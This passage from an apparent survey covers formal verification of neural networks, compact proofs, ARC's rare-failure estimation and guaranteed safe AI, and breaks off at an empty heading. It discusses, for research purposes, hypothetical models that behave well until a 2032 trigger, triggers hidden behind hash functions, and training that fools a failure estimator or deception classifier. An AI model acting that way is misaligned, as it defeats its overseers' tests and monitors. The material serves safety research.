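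Lubana and colleagues prove part of the converse, although they present it as support for the conjecture. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and fixed, equal output weights, two models that rely on attributes of different complexity cannot be linearly connected, however their units are reordered. Each unit's output is a convex function along the line, so the total can stay constant only if no unit switches on or off. Matched units in the two models must therefore be active for the same inputs, and Lubana and colleagues argue that attributes of different complexity require different patterns of activity. The theorem assumes that training makes a network use only the simplest attribute that predicts the answer. It does not cover attributes of equal complexity, and they note that linear models can be connected whatever features they use.

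A refund system shows how much that exception permits. The system pays w₁ times the invoice amount plus w₂ times the amount the customer claims, and the true reward is the negative of the payment error. In every training case, the two amounts are equal. In deployment, a customer with a $50 invoice claims $500.

| Policy | w₁ | w₂ | Training loss | Payment in deployment | True reward in deployment |
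|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | $50 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | $500 | −450 |
| C | −1 | 2 | 0 | $950 | −900 |

The training loss is zero on the whole line between any two of these policies, because w₁ + w₂ is always 1. A, the only correct policy, is therefore connected to B, and B is connected to C. Larger weights of opposite sign can make the deployment loss arbitrarily large without creating a barrier. A flat training loss between two policies therefore puts no lower bound on the true reward of either one outside the data. B is also a case of goal misgeneralisation.

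Lubana and colleagues define a stronger property, mechanistic connectivity, which also requires loss to stay low along the path on inputs altered by each intervention. In the refund system, the altered inputs are cases where the claim and the invoice differ. A developer who has such cases and the correct rewards for them can test policy B on them and see that it overpays, without examining the line to any other policy.

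## Proving properties of a finished network

Neural network verification aims to prove or disprove that a network has a given property for every input in a stated set. Testing the refund system on a thousand disputed claims, by contrast, doesn't guarantee how it will handle the next one. Verification works on the finished weights, so it needs no theory of how training produced them.

### The verification problem

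Given a network f, a set X of inputs and a set S of acceptable outputs, the task is to prove that f(x) lies in S for every x in X. Verification tools look for a counterexample, an input in X whose output falls outside S (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). If they can show that none exists, the property holds. The most widely studied property is local robustness. For a photograph that the network classifies correctly, this means the network must assign the same class to every image whose pixel values differ from the photograph's by at most ε.

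A network with two ReLU units shows how the proofs work. Let x lie between 0 and 1, and let

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1).

The second unit is off up to x = 0.5, and the output is x. The output above 0.5 is x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x, so the output never exceeds 0.5. Suppose we want a computer to prove that the output never exceeds 0.6.

Interval bound propagation, the method that requires the least computation, carries a range of values through the network layer by layer. The inputs to the two units lie in [0, 1] and [−1, 1]. After ReLU, both units lie in [0, 1], so their difference lies in [−1, 1]. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. An output of 1 would require the first unit to be 1 and the second to be 0, but the first unit reaches 1 only at x = 1, where the second is also 1. The bound is loose because the method subtracts the two ranges as if the units could vary independently.

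Such errors grow quickly with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval bounds for some hidden layers in networks with 256 units per layer, the final bounds moved by up to 6 in a network labelled as having four layers and by up to 792 in one with six.

A tighter method, CROWN, bounds each unit by a linear function of the network's input, which preserves the connection between units. For any slope λ between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) is at least λz. The first unit is always on, so

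f(x) ≤ x − λ(2x − 1).

With λ = 0 or λ = 1, this bound only shows that the output is at most 1. With λ = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.5, the exact maximum. An extension called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent.

### Branch and bound

In larger networks, even the best slopes often leave the bounds too loose. A tool can then split the problem into two cases, one where a given unit is on and one where it is off. In the example, splitting on the second unit gives f(x) = x in one case and f(x) = 1 − x in the other, both straight lines that are easy to bound exactly.

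Branch and bound repeats this step. It computes bounds for each part, discards the parts where the bounds prove the property, and splits the rest. Once the state of every unit is fixed, a ReLU network is linear on that part, so the procedure must end with a proof or a counterexample. Verifiers that guarantee this are called complete. Incomplete verifiers stop after computing bounds and may return "unknown", but they never report a false property as true. Complete verification can be slow because N undecided units can produce up to 2ᴺ parts.

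Nobody knows a way to avoid this growth in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved in their 2017 paper on the Reluplex verifier that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a fast method for finding one could be used to quickly solve every other problem whose answers are quick to check.

The two-unit network helps to show why. Its output is 0 only if x is exactly 0 or 1, so if each input has its own copy, the copies all output 0 only when every input is a truth value. Another unit can test a logical clause such as "a or b or not c". For truth values, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. Suppose the property to prove is that, for every input, at least one of these outputs is positive. A counterexample makes them all 0, so it is an assignment of truth values that satisfies every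 clause. Finding such an assignment is a classic NP-complete problem.

### What current tools can verify

An annual competition tests verification tools on problems that each combine a network, a property and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The regular track had 3,373 problems across 24 benchmarks, up from 16 benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant, finished close behind.

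These are some of the benchmarks:

| Task | Parameters | Input values | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling a simulated drone | 275 | 6 | Stability within a region |
| Classifying encoded sentences | 4,000 | 30 | Correct class throughout a box |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Ten rules for turn advice |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Local robustness |
| Image networks for 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Local robustness |
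| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | Robustness to changes in one or more pixels |

The 94% is the success rate on these problems, not on networks in general. Nearly a third of the problems, 1,080, involve the tiny sentence classifiers. The vision transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to verify. Properties that cover every state of a system appear mostly in small control problems, such as one benchmark's tasks, which have two to six state variables.

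Larger robustness problems remain difficult even when training has prepared the network for verification. For one benchmark, α,β-CROWN spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 properties for each of six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. It left about 5% of the properties undecided overall, and 14% for the hardest network. That network classified 85% of test images correctly, but the tool could prove robustness to changes of at most 2/255 of the brightness scale for only 60%.

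A proof by computer also depends on the verifier being correct. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample; the winner did so once. Rounding is another difficulty because many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, while computers calculate with limited precision. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to the boundary of a property can be valid or invalid depending on how the network is run. They eventually want to require tools to supply proofs that other software can check.

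Memory also limits the size of the networks that can be verified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the calculations between two graphics processors. Splitting both the weights and the matrices used for the bounds cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes, but deeper networks then needed much looser interval bounds in some layers. Splitting only the stored weights left the bounds unchanged and cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. During branch and bound, however, most of the memory went to the slopes for individual units, which this method does not split. Adding processors therefore helps with storage, but the number of cases still grows exponentially.

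Language models are much larger. The 70-billion-parameter model for which Lotfi and colleagues computed generalisation bounds is about 500 times the size of VGG-16 and a million times the size of the competition's vision transformers. The inputs are an even greater obstacle. A small box around a photograph contains all its slightly altered versions, but no such box contains all the ways to ask a question. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box must, in the worst case, try them all. The paper therefore recommends input sets whose structure a proof can use, such as all strings that fit a formal grammar.

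The sentence benchmark shows what proofs about language currently cover. One task is to recognise when users ask whether they are talking to a machine. A language model converts a question and its paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks a small classifier on the smallest box that contains these lists. The proof does not cover the language model. If the model converts a new paraphrase into a list outside the box, the guarantee does not apply.

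### Compact proofs

A proof can cover every input without trying each one if it uses knowledge of how the network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, that find the largest number in a list. In the main experiment, each list had four numbers from 0 to 63, which gives 16.8 million possible inputs. The researchers trained 151 transformers from different random seeds, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

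The property to prove was a lower bound on accuracy averaged over all inputs. Each proof strategy pairs a program that computes a bound from the weights with a mathematical argument that the bound never exceeds the true accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

To find shorter proofs, the researchers used mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's weights to determine what algorithm they implement. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, then copies the numbers it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output. One strategy, called cubic because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and possibly one other. It allows for the worst order of the numbers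 and extends the result to the remaining sequences. Sub-cubic strategies reduce the computation further by using simplified descriptions of the network's parts.

| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, two parts simplified further | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement of the bound | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

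The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than running the network on every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 percentage points lower. Making the proof another sixteen times shorter lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the network's mechanism. Some evidence also suggested that the guaranteed accuracy fell less when that understanding matched the network more faithfully.

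Even the cubic bound allows errors on nearly 800,000 of the possible inputs and, like other bounds on averages, cannot rule out a rare but serious failure. The task is also unusually favourable, because the right answer is exactly defined and there are few enough inputs to check the proofs by brute force.

### Why unexplained errors compound

An explanation of a network's weights is never exact. Subtracting the part researchers understand leaves a remainder that looks like noise, which Gross and colleagues call structureless error. It was small in their models. The main pattern in the matrix that controls attention had a strength of about 7,800, and the next strongest about 13. But a proof has to bound the remainder too, and if nobody knows how the errors in one part of the network combine with those in the next, the bound has to cover the worst possible combination.

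Suppose a calculation multiplies several factors, and a proof bounds each one only to within 10%. The result could be up to 1.1⁴ = 1.46 times the estimate with four factors, and up to 45 times the estimate with 40. If the errors were independent, averaged zero and had a typical size of 10%, the typical error in the result would be only about 20% for four factors and 70% for 40. The worst case grows much faster because all the errors are in the same direction.

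Deep networks combine many more parts than the transformers in this experiment, so a bound can become vacuous even if the network works well and researchers have explained most of each part. To avoid this, researchers would have to find structure in the unexplained remainder or accept something weaker than a proof, such as a heuristic explanation, which makes assumptions about how the errors behave.

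### Circuits with provable guarantees

Verification can also test whether an explanation is right. In interpretability, a circuit is a part of a network that supposedly accounts for a certain behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing the rest of the network at constant values and comparing outputs on sample inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead require

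‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

for every input z in a continuous region, where f_C is the circuit and f_G the full network. They join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, so that an ordinary verifier can bound the difference between the two outputs. A second guarantee concerns the constants. It requires the circuit to stay close to the network whatever values the remaining parts could take on inputs from the region.

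They also examine what it means for a circuit to be as small as possible. In their example, a network combines six components by exclusive or, which gives 1 when an odd number of components are 1. The network's output always equals the input x₂. The first component computes x₂, and the second and third both compute x₁. These three form a correct circuit because the two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing any one of the three makes the circuit incorrect, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves a correct circuit with one component. A search that tries only single removals would therefore stop too early. Repeating single removals until none works can still take a number of verifier calls proportional to the square of the number of components.

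In experiments on image networks, circuits found by sampling stopped agreeing with the network after tiny changes to the input, while the new method certified agreement throughout the input region. This certificate proves that the circuit explains the network in that region, but it doesn't prove that the network's behaviour is desirable.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied related methods to GPT-2, a language model whose small version has 124 million parameters. They asked whether an attention head still attends most to the same token when the numbers that represent the prompt change slightly. Earlier work had classified two heads in the first layer as detectors of repeated words. For changes of at most 0.0005, they could certify that one head's top token stayed the same on all 60 test prompts, but could certify this for the other head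 on only one prompt.

The changes are too small to represent a different prompt. According to Zhang and colleagues, a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance from a token to its nearest replacement. They call all their certified results sound, but the results for layers after the first are not strictly proofs, because they use an error term estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor. For the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the method took about 45 minutes per sample and certified 41% of cases, while a search for counterexamples had found none in 91%.

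### Incompleteness and undecidability

Some researchers argue that verification faces a limit that no improvement in the tools could overcome. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, encodes an input, the system's output and a safety policy together as one string x. P(x) is the statement that the output complies with the policy. K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, is the length of the shortest program that prints x. The theorem concerns any formal system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can list. For every sufficiently large n, such a system cannot prove

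P(x) and K(x) > n

for any x.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the system could prove such a statement. A program could then search through all proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, and print the x in it. This program needs only a fixed part plus about log n bits to store n, so for large n it is shorter than n bits. Since the program prints x, the complexity of x is below n, and the proven statement is false.

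The theorem rules out only a proof that an instance both complies with a policy and has complexity above n. It does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant instances above a given complexity. The obstacle is the claim about complexity, which Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 to be unprovable for large n, and a verifier does not need to prove it. Suppose a policy forbids a car to go faster than 50 km/h. The input may be a camera image that takes millions of bits to describe, but comparing the chosen speed with 50 proves compliance. Whenever a program can check a policy, the record of its run proves compliance for each compliant instance, however complex.

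There are policies that no program can fully check, such as a rule that the system may output only programs that never stop. For these, any sound formal system leaves some compliant instances without a proof, though a particular network may still have a short proof of a particular property. Hasan's suggested remedy, attaching a proof to each output, can be good practice, but it would not help with an instance that has no proof.

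Undecidability results are similarly limited in scope. They concern what a single checker can do for every member of a broad class, so they don't imply that a particular network is impossible to check. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Nayebi's result is about the class of agents that an attacker might have altered.

An algorithm can always decide whether a fixed feed-forward ReLU network satisfies a property written with linear inequalities. A network with N units has at most 2ᴺ on/off patterns, it is linear within each pattern, and standard methods can solve each linear case. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) treats this decidability for a whole language of properties. The collision-avoidance networks have 300 units and so up to about 10⁹⁰ patterns, which is too many to list, but branch and bound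 can discard large groups of them at once.

Bollig's notes also cover recurrent networks, which can process sequences of any length. A basic verification question is undecidable for these networks. A language model with a fixed prompt limit and finite-precision arithmetic has finitely many inputs, so a question about its next token is decidable in principle, but there are too many possible prompts to check them all in practice. If the model can also use unlimited external memory, the system may behave like an arbitrary program, and this argument no longer applies.

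### Writing down the property

All these methods need a mathematical statement of what the network should do. As Bollig observes, it is extremely hard to define which images show a dog, and anyone who could would probably not need a neural network to recognise dogs. Robustness can be stated without such a definition because it is a comparison between the network's answer on one image and its answers on nearby images. Fairness can sometimes be stated in a similar way, for example by requiring that a sensitive attribute not affect a credit decision.

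One competition benchmark includes a network that draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance. There is no formula for the distance of a vehicle in a picture, so a second network estimates it, and the verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. If the second network misjudges a picture, this property can hold even though the vehicle is in the wrong place.

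"Does not deceive the user" is harder to define than either. Whether an answer deceives depends on what the user already believes, what the user will conclude from it and what is true outside the conversation. Nobody has yet expressed this as a condition on a network's inputs and outputs. A developer could train a classifier to score answers for deception and, with far stronger tools than exist today, prove that a language model's answers always score low. But the classifier would be a proxy for honesty, so the proof would still hold if the model deceived users in ways the classifier missed.

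## Estimating failure rates where proof is out of reach

A developer who cannot prove that a network never causes harm might still be able to estimate how often it does. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, wants to compute such estimates from a network's weights. ARC supported the work on compact proofs by Gross and colleagues but considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable in the long term.

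### From proofs to heuristic explanations

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains why proof is often out of reach. As the compact proofs showed, a proof has to allow for the worst combination of unexplained errors. Ruling that combination out requires proving a lack of structure, which mathematicians often can't do even in simple cases. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, although the digits look random.

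A heuristic explanation is an estimate that assumes there is no structure except what somebody has pointed out, and it can be revised when somebody points out more. For example, in the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), each input is true half the time, so each bracket is true a quarter of the time. If the brackets were independent, the circuit would output TRUE on 1/16 of inputs. But x₂ appears in both, and accounting for this raises the estimate to 1/8, which is correct.

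ARC wrote a heuristic explanation for the small transformers that Gross and colleagues had studied. It approximated the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did. Unlike a proven lower bound, however, such an estimate can be higher than the true accuracy.

### Surprise accounting

ARC proposed measuring the quality of an explanation in bits. An event with probability q carries log₂(1/q) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. The total surprise is the number of bits in the explanation, counting each feature that could have been otherwise, plus the surprise that remains once the explanation is known.

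ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE on all 256 combinations. Its two halves read the same inputs, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. Without an explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits still surprising | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
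| Also how the NOT gates match | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also how the AND and OR gates match | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, which leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 bits. The NOT gates follow a pattern across 15 pairs of corresponding positions in the two halves. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits and shows that the halves tend to disagree, but that raises the chance of TRUE only to 78%, so the total barely falls. The explanation in the last row also includes the fact that wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate, which takes 7 bits for 7 pairs. One half is then the exact negation of the other, just as (NOT x) OR (NOT y) negates x AND y, so one of the two must be true.

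In this case the best explanation is also a proof. It is the best because the circuit's designer built the second half by negating a random first half, which fixed the same 23 features. For a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, ARC expects no explanation to do better than treating the output as random.

### The matching sampling principle

Hilton (2025) recalls in *Low probability estimation* that ARC found it hard to say why an explanation needs low surprise in particular. ARC now asks whether an explanation makes good estimates possible, and compares those estimates with random sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* almost formally states a conjecture about this comparison, called the matching sampling principle.

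Let M(c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ, where c is a context, such as the question being asked, and x is a random input. For every architecture there should be an estimator G. For every θ there should be a string of advice π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every N the estimator takes no longer than the order of N runs of the network and

average over c of [G − E_x M(c, x)]² ≤ (1/N) · average over c of Var_x M(c, x).

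The right side is the expected squared error of averaging N random samples. The contexts stop the advice from simply containing the answer. Advice of limited length cannot list the answers for every c, so it has to describe the network.

G must also be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. ARC's working rule is that G may never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles the behaviour it has examined. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, the advice suggests an average output of 0, and G checks 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1, but a mechanistic one would return 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, unless it had a reason to expect the other inputs to behave the same way.

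ARC defends the principle by arguing that any departure from a naive estimate either has a cause, which the advice can identify, or is an accident small enough to check directly. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits but only ten affect its output, and by chance it outputs 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Distinguishing 49% from 50% by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the advice identifies the ten bits, G can find the exact rate by running all 1,024 combinations.

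Good advice is of little use if nobody can find it. In the "train and explain" version of the principle, a second algorithm monitors training and produces the advice as the network learns, in time proportional to the training time. Accuracy is then averaged over the random seeds of training as well as over contexts. In the average-case version, the weights are random and there is no advice, because a typical random network has no special structure to describe.

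### Why rare failures are the case that matters

Sampling is good enough for common failures. For a failure with probability p, the average of N samples has a squared error of about p/N, and when p is far below 1/N, the samples almost always contain no failures. Such rare failures can still matter, because a deployed system may handle far more inputs than its developers tested, and a change in circumstances can make a rare trigger common. Hilton's example is a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To see it fail, testers would have to forge documents from 2032 well enough to convince it. With a good estimator of rare failures, they could instead randomise the details they cannot guess, such as the president's name, as long as a convincing combination has some small probability.

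The principle as stated does not guarantee this. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that a guess of zero is very accurate for a rare event. If the event has probability p, the guess has squared error p², which is below the expected squared error of sampling, about p/N for N samples, whenever p is below 1/N. An estimator that always outputs zero therefore matches sampling for every failure too rare for sampling to find. ARC hopes that a mechanistic method that matches sampling on all networks will do much better on highly structured ones, such as trained networks, but this is an additional conjecture.

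### Experiments with small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimators on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight distributions of random text, such as Python code fragments or Spanish words, with each token drawn independently. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token first. They ran 4.3 billion samples for each model and distribution to estimate the true probabilities, and picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest tokens, this reference value is based on only about four occurrences. Each estimator could then run the model only 65,536 times.

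Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that favours the rare event and corrects for the change. If the new distribution makes an input a million times as likely, each occurrence of the event on that input counts as a millionth of an occurrence. One method adjusted the probability of each token separately, and the other searched for combinations of tokens.

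A third method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), works on the model's last internal activations. It splits each one into a part along a direction that leads to the target token and a remainder, then pairs every part with every remainder. This turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones, but it assumes that the two parts are independent. The fourth method fits a bell curve to the target token's score relative to the highest score.

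On average, both kinds of importance sampling, which search for actual failures, beat QLD, which estimates from activations. QLD beat the bell curve, which was barely better than the best constant guess. That constant stands for ordinary sampling, which would almost never have produced these events. Of the two kinds of importance sampling, adjusting tokens separately worked better on the smaller models, and searching for combinations worked better on the larger ones.

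That ranking depends on how one scores errors. Wu and Hilton penalized an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Importance sampling often returned zero, so before scoring they adjusted every method's outputs with a formula fitted to known true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would have those probabilities in deployment. They propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalize underestimates relative to overestimates.

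They also propose a new estimator that reaches a rare event in stages. If a tenth of the simulated activations pass each stage, nine stages reach a probability of one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates are penalized about equally, this method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized much more, QLD could do better, because it tends to overestimate. The new method samples from a distribution fitted to the activations, so its estimates are biased wherever the fit is wrong.

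Importance sampling relies on finding inputs that cause failure, and better scoring cannot always make that search feasible. Wu and Hilton consider a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is computationally infeasible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy if one treats the output as random. A model could hide a trigger behind such a function, and importance sampling would then estimate the failure probability as zero.

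### Random networks

ARC then turned to a simpler case, networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The task is to compute a given network's average output from its weights when the inputs are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1.

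This is exact for the first layer. A unit with weights 3 and 4 receives a normal input with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5, and its average after ReLU is 5/√(2π), or about 2. From the second layer on, a unit's inputs are no longer exactly normal, so the method tracks cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution. The first- and second-order cumulants are the means and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from normality. If the method tracks cumulants up to order K in a network of width n, its mean squared error shrinks like 1/nᴷ.

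Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers and large enough n, the best version reaches a given accuracy in about 1/n of the time that sampling takes. The theorem covers polynomial activation functions and error targets that shrink fast enough with width, and accuracy is averaged over random weights. In experiments on ReLU networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the method's error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling for the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers it was 10 to 100 times smaller, and with eight the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4. In actual running time, the unoptimised code is often slower than sampling.

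The method also had a large advantage for rare events. The team estimated how often an internal value would exceed a threshold, using about as much arithmetic as running 5,695 samples. For probabilities around one in 570,000, about a hundred times rarer than one event in that many samples, the typical error was under 30%. The method outperformed all the alternatives for probabilities down to nearly one in 57 million.

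ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares this result to part of the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be a rule for updating the advice after each training step, which ARC does not have. Training can make specific high-order cumulants important, and the present method ignores them. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, for two-layer networks where only the second layer is trained. Estimation for very deep and narrow random networks is also an open problem. ARC has since launched a public contest on random MLPs, with at least $100,000 in prizes for later rounds.

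### Facts that a network takes from the world

A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of history and the training text, and nobody could derive that reason from the weights alone. An explanation of the model's behavior therefore has to assume such empirical regularities. But it might then also assume that the model behaves well when asked to, since this was true in every test. The same assumption could be made about a model that will start misbehaving in 2032, because it would also behave well in every test before then.

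Forbidding such assumptions doesn't work either. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the moon orbits the earth without learning any theory that connects the two. A program that had to explain both facts could use its whole budget working out a theory of gravity and never reach the part of the network that matters for safety. The problem is worse for a model that searches the web or talks to people, because its success depends on things outside its weights.

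ARC replies by separating the network from the source of its inputs. It accepts that only measurement can show how often people ask for homework help. It considers sampling safe for that purpose because training has optimised the network to look good to the developers, but nothing has optimised the world to do so, apart from deliberately poisoned data. Everything the network computes from its inputs, including any good behaviour, would still need a mechanistic explanation and could not be assumed. Someone could still assume good behaviour indirectly by describing the inputs as "those on which this model behaves well", but that description is about as complicated as the model, so a preference for simple assumptions would exclude it.

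This is a good answer for closed systems such as board games, where the rules define everything. For language models, the difficulty becomes describing the inputs. ARC can handle the case where inputs follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean, by estimating the mean from samples and calculating the rest. This is more accurate than running the samples through the network. Human conversation has no such formula, and ARC says it has spent very little time on concrete versions of this problem.

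### What an estimate would certify

An estimated failure rate of one in a billion would apply only to one distribution of inputs and one formally defined event. For a language model, a second model would probably define the event by labeling outputs as catastrophic. ARC acknowledges that a smarter model might fool this second model, so the estimate would have the same weakness as a proof about a deception classifier.

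The estimate also would not be an upper limit. The principle bounds an average squared error, and answering "never" for systems that all fail once in a thousand runs gives an average squared error of only one in a million. The estimate also depends heavily on the presumption of independence. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, and about three million samples are enough to estimate it. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher.

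ARC wants to train models to lower the estimate, which would turn the estimate into a proxy reward. Training could then lower it either by making failures rarer or by making the estimator wrong. In the example, training might make each condition slightly rarer but make all three more likely to occur together, so that the estimate falls while the true risk rises. The theorem about random networks does not rule this out, because training selects the weights.

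So far, Wu and colleagues have trained a network on an estimate only in a very small case, in which a student network of width 8 learned to imitate a random teacher network of width 16. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, and they minimised an average difference rather than the rate of a rare failure.

As a defence, ARC proposes watching all of training, so that whatever the network learns also enters the advice. Inspecting only the finished weights might not be enough, since most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled until its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC admits that it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding learned structure and turning it into advice.

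## How far guarantees reach in deployed systems

Developers deploy reward-trained systems without waiting for such proofs or estimates. Even knowing a network's outputs would not show whether it is safe in use, because harm depends on their effects. For example, the same command to a pump can be safe when a valve is open and dangerous when it is shut.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose an approach called guaranteed safe AI, in which developers prove claims about a system's effects on its surroundings. It has three components. A world model describes those effects mathematically. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

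The world model has to predict the consequences of any output in enough detail to express the specification. Engineers already write such models by hand for aircraft controllers, but people are much harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model allow for a set of things a person might do, and that the proof cover all of them. For example, a self-driving car's model might allow any pedestrian to step into the road at up to 2 metres per second. The model doesn't have to predict which pedestrians will do this, but the car must drive slowly enough near all of them to avoid hitting anyone who does. The proof becomes more reliable as the model allows for more behaviour, but the added caution makes the car less useful.

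The model of the environment should include an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps but only about 37% over 1,000.

A system can satisfy a specification completely, which is not true of many rewards. A robot that earns a point per sweep can always gain by sweeping more, but one that only has to keep the risk of injury below a set limit gains nothing by lowering it further. Dalrymple and colleagues think people should ideally set such limits through collective deliberation. They concede that "never give harmful advice" is much harder to formalise.

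Verification ranges from ad hoc tests to proofs short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues count a guarantee as strong only if it bounds the probability of failure, or at least how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unexamined. An untrusted AI can write the proof, because a checker of a few hundred lines of code can confirm it.

### The dispute over the world model

Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but this ruled out only faults in that software. According to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, software accounts for about 20% of the risk to a Mars mission, and about half of all Mars missions have failed. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only to about 40%.

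The essay argues that the gap would be much larger for the dangers that most worry AI researchers. For example, predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. A reply published with the essay objects that the proposal was to check narrower questions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The synthesiser could meet this requirement by comparing each order with a list, which would be useful, but it could still make a dangerous sequence that wasn't listed.

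In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a popular software-testing library objects that the three components only shift the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. The speaker would rather researchers spent that time working out directly which threats matter and why.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, and explicit assumptions are easier to monitor, but stating an assumption doesn't make it more likely to be correct. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. But this shows only that the world is predictable enough for some plans, because a dangerous system needs just one that works and can choose one with predictable steps. A safety proof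 has to cover every plan the system might choose.

### From gatekeepers to verified software

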